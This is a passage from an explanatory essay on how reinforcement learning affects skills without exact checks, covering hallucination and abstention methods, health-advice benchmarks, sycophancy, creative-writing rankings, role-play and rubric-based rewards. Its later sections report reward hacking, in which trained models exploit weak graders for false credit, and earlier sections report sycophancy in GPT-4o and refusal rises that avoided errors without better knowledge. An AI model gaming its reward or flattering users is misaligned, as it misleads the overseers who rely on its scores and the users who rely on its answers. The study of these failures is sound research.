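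Li and Ng kept the ordinary reward for a right answer on the mathematics problems, so they never penalised the false starts that are useful in mathematics. This avoids the conflict that makes memorised errors the best argument for the strict reading. The two kinds of problem still competed somewhat, since the MATH-500 score fell when Li and Ng increased the number of factual questions to 8,000.

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) further trained two 7-billion-parameter models that had already learned to reason, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini split each chain of thought into small factual claims and checked them against a knowledge base. The reward was the share of claims the knowledge base supported, plus 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining or −1 for a wrong answer, and another point for correct formatting. Considering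 only the points for right, wrong and declined answers, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than two-thirds sure.

On 300 SimpleQA questions, the distilled model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. It answered five questions correctly before training and five afterwards, so the drop in wrong answers came entirely from refusing more often.

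The fact check contributed little to the drop in hallucination. When the model was rewarded only for formatting and supported claims, it answered 80.7% of the questions wrongly, compared with 74.0% when it was rewarded for formatting alone. When the full reward included a penalty for declining instead of a bonus, 78.7% of its answers were wrong, about the same as before training. On the Chinese version of SimpleQA, adding the fact check to the answer reward raised the share of wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%. Ren and colleagues present the method mainly as a way of supervising the reasoning, but in their results the bonus for declining accounted for most of the drop.

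Mathematical ability showed no sign of decline. Averaged over five attempts per problem, scores on AIME 2025 rose from 29.3% to 34.0% for the distilled model and from 34.7% to 38.0% for the other, though with only 30 problems these gains are too small to mean much. These results are evidence against the conclusion Yin and colleagues drew from their tool experiments, that reducing hallucination unavoidably lowers ability.

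Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, object that a chain of reasoning can consist entirely of true statements that have nothing to do with the question. They gave models a question and a set of documents, and removed a necessary document from some of the sets so that "I don't know" became the right answer. Their verifier checks whether each step uses the documents needed to answer the question. Steps that fail this check get no credit even if the response is successful, and steps that pass it are not penalized if the response is unsuccessful.

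The reward for an answer depends on how good the model was to begin with. If it originally got a share x of the questions right and hallucinated on a share y, a right answer scores y, a hallucination scores −x and an unnecessary refusal scores 0. Answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model's confidence is above x ÷ (x + y). This threshold is higher for models that start out better, and is 80% for a model that starts with 60% right and 15% hallucinated.

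After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hallucinated on 7.3% of questions across three sets, compared with 14.4% after standard GRPO, and was right about equally often (82.4% and 82.8%). On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, it scored 14.6 points higher than the GRPO model. Because this compares two models trained on questions about documents, it doesn't show whether either became better or worse at mathematics than the untrained model.

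Gui and colleagues also retested the two earlier methods on their own questions. The Qwen model hallucinated on 16.2% of them before training, 18.3% after FSPO and 20.1% after KnowRL. But both methods substantially reduced a Llama model's hallucination rate, which started at 30.4%. Researchers usually get better results from their own method than from a competitor's, so this isn't a neutral test. Still, the results suggest these gains depend a good deal on the starting model and the kind of question.

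### Fewer errors or fewer answers

A model can avoid errors by answering less, and companies have chosen very different balances between answering and declining. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic's tests concentrated on behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and helping with misuse (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). In OpenAI's tests, which produced the hallucination results, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined up to 70% of the questions they didn't know how to answer, according to AiNews' *openai and anthropic share models for joint ai safety testing*, while o3 and o4-mini tried to answer far more often and hallucinated more. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba suggested that the best balance was probably somewhere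 in between, with OpenAI's models declining more often and Anthropic's less.

A refusal rate doesn't show how many of the declined questions the model would have got right. If a model declines at random, its accuracy on the questions it still answers stays the same. That accuracy rises if the model can tell what it knows, because it then declines mostly questions it would have got wrong.

The controlled experiments allow this check. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is useful here because it uses the ordinary answer key to decide when to reward abstention. The model attempts each problem sixteen times. If every attempt fails, the responses that said "I don't know" earn a point, and if any attempt succeeds, they lose one. The model also has to judge its own reasoning before it gives a final answer. The table gives percentages of questions before and after each method, with the last column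 calculated from the others.

| Method and model | Comparison | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of those not declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL, Skywork-OR1-7B, on SimpleQA | Before training | 4.8 → 3.2 | 59.5 → 40.2 | 35.7 → 56.6 | 7 → 7 |
| KnowRL, distilled Qwen-7B, on SimpleQA | Before training | 3.2 → 2.8 | 62.5 → 48.3 | 34.3 → 48.9 | 5 → 5 |
| FaithRL, Qwen2.5-7B, on document questions | Standard GRPO | 82.8 → 82.4 | 14.4 → 7.3 | 2.8 → 10.3 | 85 → 92 |
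| REIN, Qwen2.5-7B, on MATH | Self-judgement without abstention | 51.2 → 50.9 | 48.8 → 32.6 | 0 → 16.5 | 51 → 61 |

(For FaithRL, a justified refusal counts as right, and only unnecessary refusals count as declined.)

The table doesn't support Ren and colleagues' view that refusals rose because their models had learned the limits of their knowledge. When they did answer, both models were about as accurate as before, which is what random refusals would produce. The models knew so few of the answers that refusing almost any question would probably avoid an error, so SimpleQA is a poor test of whether models this small can tell what they know.

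FaithRL and REIN did much better. REIN's model declined about one in six of the MATH problems and lost only 0.3 points of overall accuracy, so nearly all of those refusals replaced wrong answers. But both methods were applied to easier tasks than answering from memory, as a chatbot often must. The documents in FaithRL either contained the necessary evidence or didn't, and a model that has just failed to solve an equation may have some sign that it failed, while a model that half-remembers a date has less evidence of whether it is right.

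### Does recovery mean that the loss was a passing phase?

Li and Ng's models are the clearest counterexample to the strict reading, because they became more reliable about facts even though four-fifths of their training problems were ordinary mathematics. These were short runs on small models, however, and the damage may grow as training gets longer. GPT-5 is some evidence against this, since its developers presumably trained it for far longer, but OpenAI has disclosed too little to settle the matter. For facts, the strict reading now needs evidence of a loss that persists after developers have tried to score accuracy, and studies of these repairs have found only mixed results, such as the Qwen retests.

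The default reading fits the details better. KnowRL's reduction in wrong answers disappeared when Ren and colleagues changed only the reward for declining to answer, from positive to negative. In the Meta experiment, rewarding only precision and detail made the answers less relevant, and GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. When relevance replaced detail in the reward, relevance recovered and the preference rate rose to 54.4%.

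Someone who holds the transitional reading can accept all of this. Training recipes mature as developers notice what went wrong and add signals for it, so a loss they can repair this way is in practice a passing phase. Huang and colleagues' method strengthens this argument because it needs no new checker. Some of the gain doesn't need a new reward either. In Gui and colleagues' tests, standard GRPO cut the Llama model's hallucinations from 30.4% to 16.1%. The training data included questions whose stored answer was "I don't know", so the ordinary answer check already rewarded justified refusals. It is hard to say whether this improvement came from giving a neglected skill its own signal or from using better data.

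This reply is convincing for abstention, and fairly convincing for facts. But it turns the transitional reading into a prediction about how much checking developers will find worthwhile, and the computing required varies a great deal. Gui and colleagues' checks added only 13.7% to the computing time, which they attribute mainly to reusing stored computations and running many checks at once. Their datasets also listed the evidence for each question, whereas Chen and colleagues had to search the web for it. The Meta checker ran on 32 processors, compared with 40 for generating responses and training the model, which had only 8 billion parameters. Both methods could check a claim against a document, but relevance could be judged only by another model, in this case the 8-billion-parameter model that training started from. Its judgments were good enough to improve relevance as rated by GPT-4o,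 which is encouraging for other skills of this kind. But GPT-4o is also a language model, and if both judges favored the same bad habit, the final score would not have revealed it.

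## Have writing, judgement and other skills without a checkable answer improved too?

Some have. By OpenAI's own measurements, its models give better health advice than they did in the spring of 2026 and flatter users less than they did in early 2025. It is less clear whether writing has improved. OpenAI's chief executive admitted that it got worse in GPT-5.2, and there is little evidence that it has recovered, although reasoning models from other companies now lead a large public vote on creative writing. In a study of one model family at different stages of training, reinforcement learning against a verifier hardly changed the quality of the model's stories. Other training stages made the stories better but much more alike.

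### Health advice

Health advice is easier to grade than prose or tact, because doctors can agree on much of what a good reply should contain. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of responses to health questions, and a grader marks which criteria each response meets. A newer test, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' uses of a chatbot. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported these scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

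| Model | Professional, raw | Average length (characters) | Professional, adjusted | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

OpenAI adjusts the scores because long answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. A response that lists every possible cause of a headache will probably meet more of them than one that picks out the two likely causes, even if a patient or a busy doctor would find the second more useful. A developer could therefore raise the score by making answers longer without making them any better. On HealthBench Professional the correction is

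adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

so a 4,000-character answer loses about 5.9 points and a 1,000-character answer gains about 2.9. OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in the models' prompts.

The length adjustment matters little for HealthBench Professional. Astra beat GPT-5.5 by 11.0 points on the raw score, and the adjustment added 1.9 to its lead because its answers were shorter. But on the older HealthBench, where the length penalty is twice as steep, Astra scored 1.5 points below GPT-5.5 before the adjustment and 1.8 above it afterwards. OpenAI thinks frontier models are close to the older test's noise ceiling, and it reports that gains on the Professional version predict gains on its other internal tests much better than gains on the older version do.

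OpenAI wrote the test, built the models and ran the comparison. It corrected Astra's scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the first run. The gains are still large enough to count against the strict reading, but they don't show a recovery, because OpenAI gives no scores for these models from before reasoning training that could establish a loss. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it used health rubrics as a training reward, so the default and transitional readings are both still possible.

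### Flattery and tone

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic, and changed the standing instructions of the version that remained. Instructions are easy to change but have less effect than training, so OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ones, and used the scores as a reward signal.

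OpenAI reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's early tests on real traffic are better evidence, because the models could have lowered these scores by learning to please whatever did the scoring. In a random sample of responses from that traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI calls the real-traffic results preliminary, and they don't cover gpt-5-thinking.

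This is fairly good evidence that developers can improve a quality by rewarding it, even when it has no exact check. It is weaker evidence about reasoning training. GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, so something else made it flatter people. OpenAI gave no score for o3, so we can't tell whether reasoning training made sycophancy better or worse.

A lower sycophancy score also doesn't guarantee tact. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model released after GPT-5, could feel "cringe", and its replies sometimes included unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. Its reply to a user who asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco began by assuring them that they weren't broken. OpenAI noted that such problems don't always show up in benchmarks.

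### What went wrong with writing in GPT-5.2

At a meeting with developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question about users' complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had limited bandwidth and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, adding that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped later GPT-5 versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

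GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 had different purposes. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it emphasised natural conversation and help with writing. Its announcement of GPT-5.2 was mostly about spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects. GPT-4.5 also answers without reasoning first, so the two models differ in far more than how much effort went into their prose.

GPT-5.2 did improve at other work that has no exact check. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports that it matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval, a set of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, while GPT-5 did so on 38.8%. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest that the lack of an exact check doesn't by itself explain why the prose got worse. Altman's explanation, that OpenAI neglected writing while it worked on other skills, fits both results.

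His explanation favours the default or transitional reading over the strict one, but it is weak evidence. He was answering a question at a public event, he gave no measurement of the decline, and an executive has an interest in describing a fault as an oversight the company can easily fix.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant five weeks later and called it a stronger writing partner. The company's evidence was one pair of poems about a Philadelphia mailman on his last day of work, with no writing score. OpenAI preferred the newer poem because it built emotion through observed detail and didn't explain it at the end. But that poem ends by comparing the sound of a mailbox lid to "something gentle ending" and adding a mailbox emoji, and some readers would surely disagree with that judgment. GPT-5.3 Instant is also the fast model, so even a convincing improvement wouldn't show that the reasoning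 model had recovered.

### How people vote on creative writing

The largest source of human judgements is Arena (2026), a site where people compare two models' responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Voters see the models' names only after choosing, which removes brand bias, according to CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*. On 22 November 2026 the creative-writing ranking covered 425 models and about 1.5 million votes. The table lists some of OpenAI's models in order of release.

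| Model | Reasons before answering | Rank in creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | No | 71 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | No | 92 |
| o3 | Yes | 149 |
| GPT-5, high setting | Yes | 163 |
| GPT-5.1, high setting | Yes | 83 |
| GPT-5.2, high setting | Yes | 145 |

These ranks support the users' complaints. They also suggest that the problem began before GPT-5.2, since voters ranked o3 and GPT-5 even lower. OpenAI had nonetheless listed writing among the three common uses it had improved most in GPT-5. GPT-5.1 recovered most of the loss, but GPT-5.2 reversed that gain. If the loss were simply fading as training recipes matured, the ranks would probably have improved more steadily.

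None of OpenAI's models was in the top fifteen in November, eight months after GPT-5.3 Instant. A model outside the top fifteen can still rank well above GPT-4.5, so this doesn't settle whether Altman's hope came true.

Other companies' results are much harder to reconcile with the strict reading. The thirteen highest entries were all reasoning models from Anthropic, Google and Meta running at high settings or above, with Claude Fable 5.2 in first place. Voters also preferred stories by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which ranked 160th, to those by its non-reasoning relative, the original DeepSeek-V3, which ranked 190th. Later versions of the two ranked about the same, at 139th and 135th. Preference rewards probably improved all these models' prose, though.

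Thinking before writing doesn't have a consistent effect. Fourteen models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and Xiaomi appear on the list twice, once with extended thinking and once without. Eight ranked higher with thinking and six ranked lower. Six of Anthropic's seven did better with thinking, while three of DeepSeek's four did worse. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was 102nd without thinking and 134th with it. These pairs measure only the effect of thinking before writing, not the effect of reasoning training.

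The ranks also exaggerate differences. Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 43 points above the fifteenth-place model, which on the usual scale for such ratings means voters would prefer it only about 56% of the time. CodeSOTA recommends treating models as tied when their margins of error overlap, so a gap of ten or twenty places may mean little. Developers have also been able to test several variants privately on the site and publish only the best.

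### One model family before and after training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could get closer to the effect of reasoning training itself, because the developers of the open model family Olmo 3 released copies from every stage of training. The researchers used versions with 7 billion parameters that share one base model but went through different training:

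- RL-Zero had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and nothing else.
- Think first learned to imitate about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. It then had training on preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning.
- Instruct went through the same three stages, but with examples from a wider range of sources and without written-out reasoning.

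Each version wrote sixteen stories for every prompt. GPT-4.1-mini compared the quality of these stories with that of the base model's, and the researchers measured how much the sixteen differed in meaning. One measure estimates how many distinct stories a set contains, so sixteen near-copies would count as one.

| Version | Preferred to the base model's stories | Distinct stories out of sixteen |
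|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 6.9 |
| RL-Zero | About 50% | About the same as base |
| Think | Over 97% | About 2.6 |
| Instruct | Over 97% | About 2.6 |

Reinforcement learning against a verifier changed neither the quality nor the variety of the stories. That counts against both the strict and default readings, since nothing in the reward protected storytelling. But the test used a base model, which has no polished style to lose. Its stories may also have been so weak that the grader saw little difference between those written before and after training. A similar test on a model that already wrote well would be more informative.

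The stages that improved the stories also made them more alike. Averaged over the study's fifteen tasks, Think lost 62% of the base model's variety when it learned to imitate the two other models, and reinforcement learning restored about 4 points. Instruct lost 38% in fine-tuning, 23% in preference training and only 5% in reinforcement learning. RL-Zero kept 93%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of Think's loss to the narrow source of its examples and advise developers to take examples from more models.

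Stopping Think from writing out its reasoning did not restore variety on most tasks, though it helped slightly with stories. The average difference in meaning between stories was 0.54 for the base model and 0.20 for Think. Suppressing the reasoning raised Think's figure by 0.046, with quality about 4% lower. Reasoning may lead a model towards familiar plots, but most of the loss is in the weights. The loss is also easy to miss in a single story, because Think's wording became more varied as its plots converged.

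This complicates the default reading's remedy. Preference training gives prose its own reward, and the result clearly scored well with a grader. But a reward that scores one story at a time can't account for the other fifteen being nearly the same. Variety is a property of the whole set, so a developer would have to reward it separately.

A separate study, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), found that post-training (all training after pretraining) makes a model's writing more predictable but barely shifts its preferences as a judge towards predictable writing. This reduces the worry that graders might prefer bland stories because training has made their own writing bland.

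### Training that targets reasoning or stories

Two smaller experiments tested writing after researchers had trained a model to reason. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) introduces a method for improving reasoning and reports its effect on Creative Writing v3, a benchmark of fifteen writing skills. Most scores held steady and several rose. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the writing, and the researchers were testing their own method.

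In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), the model learned to reason about how a story should continue. People who work in creative writing preferred its continuations to the base version's an estimated 76.5% of the time. There were twenty judgements for each pair of versions, so by a rough calculation the true figure could be between just under 60% and over 90%. In initial trials, readers almost always preferred the original author's text to any model's, so the researchers stopped including it. This is one of the few results in which people rather than a grader judged how such training affects fiction, and it suggests improvement. But the training was aimed at stories, so the result doesn't show how training on mathematics affects a model's fiction.

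### How well graders judge creative work

Much of this evidence depends on language models' ratings of prose, which are least reliable on the qualities that matter most to readers. *CLIN* (2026) compared seven models' ratings of short Persian literary texts with people's ratings. No model's ratings of how attractive or how moving a text was agreed satisfactorily with people's. Agreement about emotion and overall creativity dropped considerably when models had written the texts. This is a serious problem for studies of training, where graders see only model-written texts.

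The wording of the question also affects a grader's verdict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* checked its judges by pairing intact stories with ruined ones, such as the same words in random order. In a pilot, the check worked when judges were asked which story was "better" but failed when they were asked which was more "creative", so the paper used "better". A grader's verdict on creativity may therefore reflect little more than general quality, or not even that.

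Letting a model reason before judging creativity doesn't seem to help. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) had three models rate the creativity of drawings and AI-generated images with reasoning switched on and off, and compared the ratings with people's. Reasoning raised the correlation by at most a negligible 0.012 and lowered it by as much as 0.075, for Qwen 3.6 Plus on AI-generated images. It made almost no difference for the other two models. Longer reasoning may not be able to improve taste much, at least in these models.

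GPT-5.2 did well on one benchmark but drew complaints about its prose. It came third on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence judged by a language model, according to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a post that also expressed doubt that the model would do well in Arena's votes. EQ-Bench scores and readers' opinions measure different things, but the EQ-Bench result alone would not have led anyone to expect the complaints.

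### Role-play

For role-play, the available evidence is older and less favourable to reasoning models. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) tested 24 models on six benchmarks that ask a model to speak as a given character or answer questions about one. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, generally did poorly. Models that had learned to reason by imitating R1 did worse than the models they were built from, the same pattern Yao and colleagues found for factual recall.

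Feng and colleagues also asked 17 ordinary models to reason step by step before replying. This was more likely to lower scores than raise them on four of the benchmarks, and it raised scores on the other two. To find out why, they looked at cases in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse with reasoning. They concluded that the model divided its attention between reasoning and staying in character, and that its replies took on the formal, structured style of its reasoning. Because they examined only these cases, they can't say how common either problem is.

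The scoring is a weakness of the study. Some of the benchmarks count how many words a reply shares with a reference answer, so they can mark down a good line that differs from it. Others use a reward model or a grader. The study's own example shows how uncertain such judgements are. When someone tells the pirate Jack Sparrow that his ship has been stolen, GPT-4-Turbo without reasoning has him call it "temporarily misplaced", while o1-mini has him fear for the soul foolish enough to take it. Feng and colleagues consider the first more in character, but either would be believable in a film.

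It is unclear whether models are still weak at role-play, because all the models in Feng and colleagues' study date from early 2025 or before, and Arena's creative-writing ranking doesn't measure role-play separately. No published study seems to have measured a model's tact, or its judgement on matters whose results take years to appear, before and after reasoning training. Feng and colleagues' nearest test is a multiple-choice one on why a character acted as they did, and models tended to score lower on it when they reasoned before answering.

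## How can reinforcement learning be run where no exact check exists?

Researchers have tried three substitutes for a verifier: graders that mark an answer against a rubric, judges that pick the better of two answers, and rewards based on the probability the model assigns to a known good answer. All three have raised test scores, but each can also reward changes that don't make the model better. Rubrics have been studied most closely, and in a study at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, training on medical rubrics made a model's answers more complete but less accurate. People no longer mark every answer, but they still have to supply the criteria, preferences or reference answers.

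### How a rubric becomes a reward

In the most fine-grained rubrics, which Chen and colleagues call atomic in their survey, each criterion is a yes-or-no question, and a formula turns the grader's decisions into a score. Let w be a criterion's weight, positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. Let g be 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. A common form of the reward is

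reward = (sum of w × g over desirable criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over undesirable criteria) ÷ sum of |w| over all criteria

A response earns weight by meeting the desirable criteria and by avoiding the undesirable ones, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

Writing a rubric by hand for every prompt would be slow, so researchers often have a language model write it from the question and a reference answer. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sort criteria into essential facts and safety checks, important reasoning, optional extras, and pitfalls. Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A rubric with one criterion of each kind, and invented weights, might be:

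| Category | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 5 |
| Important | Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | 3 |
| Optional | Is short and plain | 1 |
| Pitfall | Recommends aspirin instead (which also raises the risk of bleeding) | −3 |

The weights add up to 12. The last column below shows the advantage GRPO would give each answer if these four were the whole group.

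| Answer | Weight earned | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, the two together can make you bleed. Ask your pharmacist about paracetamol. | 5 + 3 + 1 + 3 | 1.00 | +1.61 |
| Ask your pharmacist. | 0 + 3 + 1 + 3 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| No, the two together can make you bleed. Take aspirin. | 5 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 0.50 | −0.42 |
| Sorry, I can't give medical advice. | 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 | 0.33 | −1.10 |

The best answer scores highest, but the rest of the ranking is poor. The dangerous advice to take aspirin scores above the refusal, so training would discourage that advice less than the refusal. *Rubrics as Rewards* defines an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, yet in a weighted sum an answer can make up for a missing warning with points from other criteria, and here the answer without the warning still earns 0.58.

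A graded score does have one clear advantage over a pass or fail: it rarely gives a whole group the same reward, which would teach the model nothing. If each response passes with probability p, a group of G responses ends up all passing or all failing with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each response to a hard prompt has a 0.1 chance of success, all of eight responses fail 43% of the time. A rubric score can still distinguish between those failures by how close each one came to succeeding.

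Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested a rubric-based reward at Vanguard, an investment company. They trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four criteria, and checked a grader's scores against the experts' grades before using them in training. The reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. It differed between rewrites in 44% of groups, compared with only 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. The right material appeared in the top three search results up to 6% more often.

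This is better evidence for graded rewards than for expert judgement. Although the paper is about finance, the researchers trained on Natural Questions, a public set of general questions with known answers, and half of the reward came from an automatic check for those answers in the search results.

Scale AI's *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that rubrics can work. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts with rubrics. With a strong grader, its score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations it had not trained on rose from 0.214 to 0.316. But the study, three of whose researchers had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, contains the most detailed account so far of how rubric rewards fail.

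### When the grader makes mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of a rise in rubric score reflected real improvement. They did four main training runs, two on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 science prompts. The two runs in each field differed only in the grader, with one using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and the other a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the trained model's answers against the same rubrics. This reference panel did not influence training. Because the prompts, answers and rubrics were the same, any gap between the two scores had to come from the graders.

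Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three reference models rejected.

| Field | Training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
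| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the model's new credits (not of all its credits) were false. In repeat runs with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the false share of new credits again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The panel rated the larger models' answers higher, but these models exploited the grader just as readily.

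HealthBench showed the same divergence. Under the weak grader, the model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain while its training reward kept rising. Under the strong grader, it stayed close to its peak of 0.319 until the end of training.

The panel could be wrong too, so the researchers compared all the graders with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts. On a measure that weights passes and fails equally, where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong grader 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the panel's rejections of 15–28% of the strong grader's credits may be mistakes.

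The weak grader was only four to six points worse than the strong one on this measure, yet it gave about seven times as many false credits during training. Training probably magnified the difference, because a model learns to write more of the answers that earn reward, including those the grader wrongly credits. GPT-4o-mini also tended to err in the model's favour. Before training, it wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and wrongly denied 6.8%. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%.

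The researchers had a language model sort 53,447 false credits by cause. The causes fell into three groups of similar size, which the warfarin question can illustrate:

- The grader accepted part of a criterion that had several parts (36.0%). If a criterion required a warning and a reason, the grader might credit an answer that gave only the warning.
- The grader credited something the answer never stated (34.6%). An answer that suggested "a different painkiller" might get credit for warning about bleeding.
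- The grader accepted a related point in place of the exact one (29.4%). An answer might get credit because it mentioned that warfarin interacts with many medicines.

The proportions barely changed between the two graders, between medicine and science, or over the course of training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric marking in general rather than one model's weaknesses. Splitting criteria with several parts into separate ones would be a simple precaution, though they did not test this.

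They found a way to detect the problem without a panel of expensive models. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same model was to produce those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. Under the weak graders, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward gave no sign of that peak, but a developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

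In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical prompts when it could see the rubric. After training with the weak grader, it never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. Even before training, the model could write much of what the rubrics rewarded when told what to include. Ordinary users' questions come without a rubric, so the model still has to learn what to include on its own, but these runs taught it only part of that.

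### When the rubric leaves things out

A perfect grader would not solve the other problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found. They took the medical model trained with the strong grader and had the three panel models compare its answers with those of the original model. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated each quality from 1 to 7:

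| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, and only 3.6% depended on whether the answer was true. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

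Longer answers contain more claims, and so more false ones. On prompts where the model began to meet more of the "contains" criteria, it made more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for why o3 hallucinated more than o1.

The comparison may overstate the damage. The judges without a rubric considered conciseness, among other qualities, and the researchers told them to mark down answers that list many items and get several wrong. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they favour the shorter original answers. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. Each setting had only one training run, and no run used a rebalanced rubric, so the lopsided weights are a plausible cause that nobody has tested directly.

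A stronger grader reduced the loss but did not remove it. By one judge's scores, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine under the weak grader and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points under the weak grader and by 0.31 under the strong one.

In this run, medical advice had its own reward signal, but factual correctness still got worse because the signal hardly covered it. The run involved no mathematics and no exact verifier, so exact checks can't be the only source of such losses. Apparently, a reward that covers only part of what people value can damage the rest, whether a person or a program does the grading.

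### Making a rubric harder to exploit

One approach is to leave less to the grader's judgment. Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) with a model that answers questions about images. Many of the grading criteria require a definite value, such as a time, a number or a position in the image. For these, a language model only copies the value from the response, and a program compares it with the stored answer. A language model judges the remaining criteria.

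The researchers also hid the stored answer from the grading model, because it might copy that answer instead of finding the value in the response. They hid the image too, because the model might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it. To test these precautions, they wrote 1,000 bad responses of four kinds and measured how often the grader gave false credit.

| Grading setup | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
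|---|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Stored answer visible | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

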